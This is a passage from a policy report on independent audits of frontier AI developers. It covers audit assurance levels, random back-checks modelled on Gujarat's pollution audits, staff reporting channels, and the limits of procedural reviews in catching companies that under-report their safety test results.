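Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

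Thezvi is glad that OpenAI is doing this but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None appears to be assigned to compare OpenAI's public documents with its internal results either, which would be the most direct test for under-reporting. Transluce comes closest, since its review of test coverage could reveal a danger that OpenAI never tested for.

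### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from reading a developer's files for a day to working inside the company for months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The middle column below summarises their proposal, and the right-hand column is an inference about how it applies to the forms of under-reporting covered in this report.

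| Level | What the auditor does | Omissions it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information, mostly about one system | A published score the auditor can't reproduce; a mild summary of a bad result |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and assesses the company as a whole | An unpublished test or a late disclosure that appears in company records |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Some results missing from the records the company handed over |
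| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Falsified records or a deliberately hidden test |

In the invented example, a company ran three trials with students and published only the two in which its model made no difference. An AAL-1 auditor who received the files on those two could confirm that the company had reported them correctly. An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of finding the third trial in the company's records. If the company had deleted all trace of it, the auditor might need to work at AAL-4.

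Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level current practice reaches. They recommend it for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than most earlier reviews, but it came after the proposal and nobody seems to have graded it against these levels.

A higher level of audit doesn't by itself reveal a danger that nobody tested for. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. Auditors could then run tests that the company left out.

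Their plan also includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. With some extra powers, it could also run back-checks, in which a second laboratory repeats a random fifth of an auditor's tests. In one way, back-checking tests of AI models should be easier than back-checking pollution tests in Gujarat, because a developer can preserve an exact version of a model, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. An expert's opinion that a model lacks judgement would be much harder to back-check.

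### The White House accord and state laws

On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with President Trump. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that it contains no clear instructions for the reviews. A company could satisfy the wording by choosing and paying its own auditor and letting it see very little.

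State legislators have also taken up AI audits or verification, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. Gujarat's experience suggests that requiring audits is not enough. Audits there were compulsory, with severe penalties on paper, yet 29% still contained a false pass. An AI audit law also has to settle who assigns the auditor, where the fee comes from, who repeats some of the work and what the regulator does with a bad result. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution when audit reports became more accurate, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on them. If no official can act on an AI audit, its effect will depend on how customers, investors and the press respond.

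### What staff know

Auditors rely on records and on what people are willing to tell them, so they can miss things that employees may know about, such as a test that nobody wrote up, a colleague's objection that was left out of the final draft, or a decision to delay notifying a victim. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud, employees exposed more cases than auditors did. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for AI.

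Anthropic's policy gives staff a useful role in checking redactions. The company shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to update its board on these reports every quarter. But this channel covers breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a system card is misleading but can't point to a broken rule may not know whether it applies. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations, which should help in such cases.

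Staff and auditors can catch more together than separately because employees can tell auditors where to look, but employees need to feel safe doing so. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

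The terms of the new audits may add to the problem. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo can say when the company has declined to confirm something. But an employee's warning may never reach the public if no document supports it. Reuters also reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having laboratory employees observe embedded teams at work. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, which would be hard to arrange if an observer had to be present.

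### Can so few people audit a large developer?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

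Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they may not have to. Gujarat's back-checks covered only a fifth of readings. Suppose a developer publishes misleading figures for ten of its tests, and an auditor repeats each published test with a probability of 20%. The chance that the auditor picks at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If only one figure is misleading, the chance of finding it is 20%. A small team can therefore usually detect repeated misreporting but will probably miss a single serious case. The auditor also needs a complete list of tests. Sampling cannot find an embarrassing test that the developer left off the list, so random checks work best when developers also register tests in advance.

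The shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle to random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has only a handful of experienced evaluators, most of them small nonprofits. A regulator could still draw at random from a short list for each review, but one or two conflicts of interest might leave it with little choice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is that nobody has settled who will pay evaluators. A levy on developers, paid into a central pool, would follow Gujarat's example and could also help the field grow.

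Small teams also work slowly compared with the pace of AI development. METR began its review of the automated research section in March 2026 and published it in May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos Preview, and METR had to state that the review's conclusions didn't apply to that model. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

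### Audits that check only procedure

A developer can follow every step of its policy and still publish a misleading report. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". By examining the argument in the February Risk Report, METR found a problem with the use of a survey of 16 employees as evidence about automated research. A reviewer checking only procedure could have confirmed that the report contained evidence on this topic, and that the right executives had approved it, without asking whether the survey proved anything.

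Procedural reviews have some value. When Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly mattered, but also that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated those abilities.

An auditor who does examine the substance can still be limited by the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know how far results apply outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. In Gujarat, a back-check could compare an auditor's figure with the factory's actual emissions. An AI auditor can establish which version of a model the developer tested, how many times it ran the test and whether it published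 every result. But if the test is a poor guide to how the model behaves in a hospital or on a government server, a second laboratory that repeats it will get the same misleading result.
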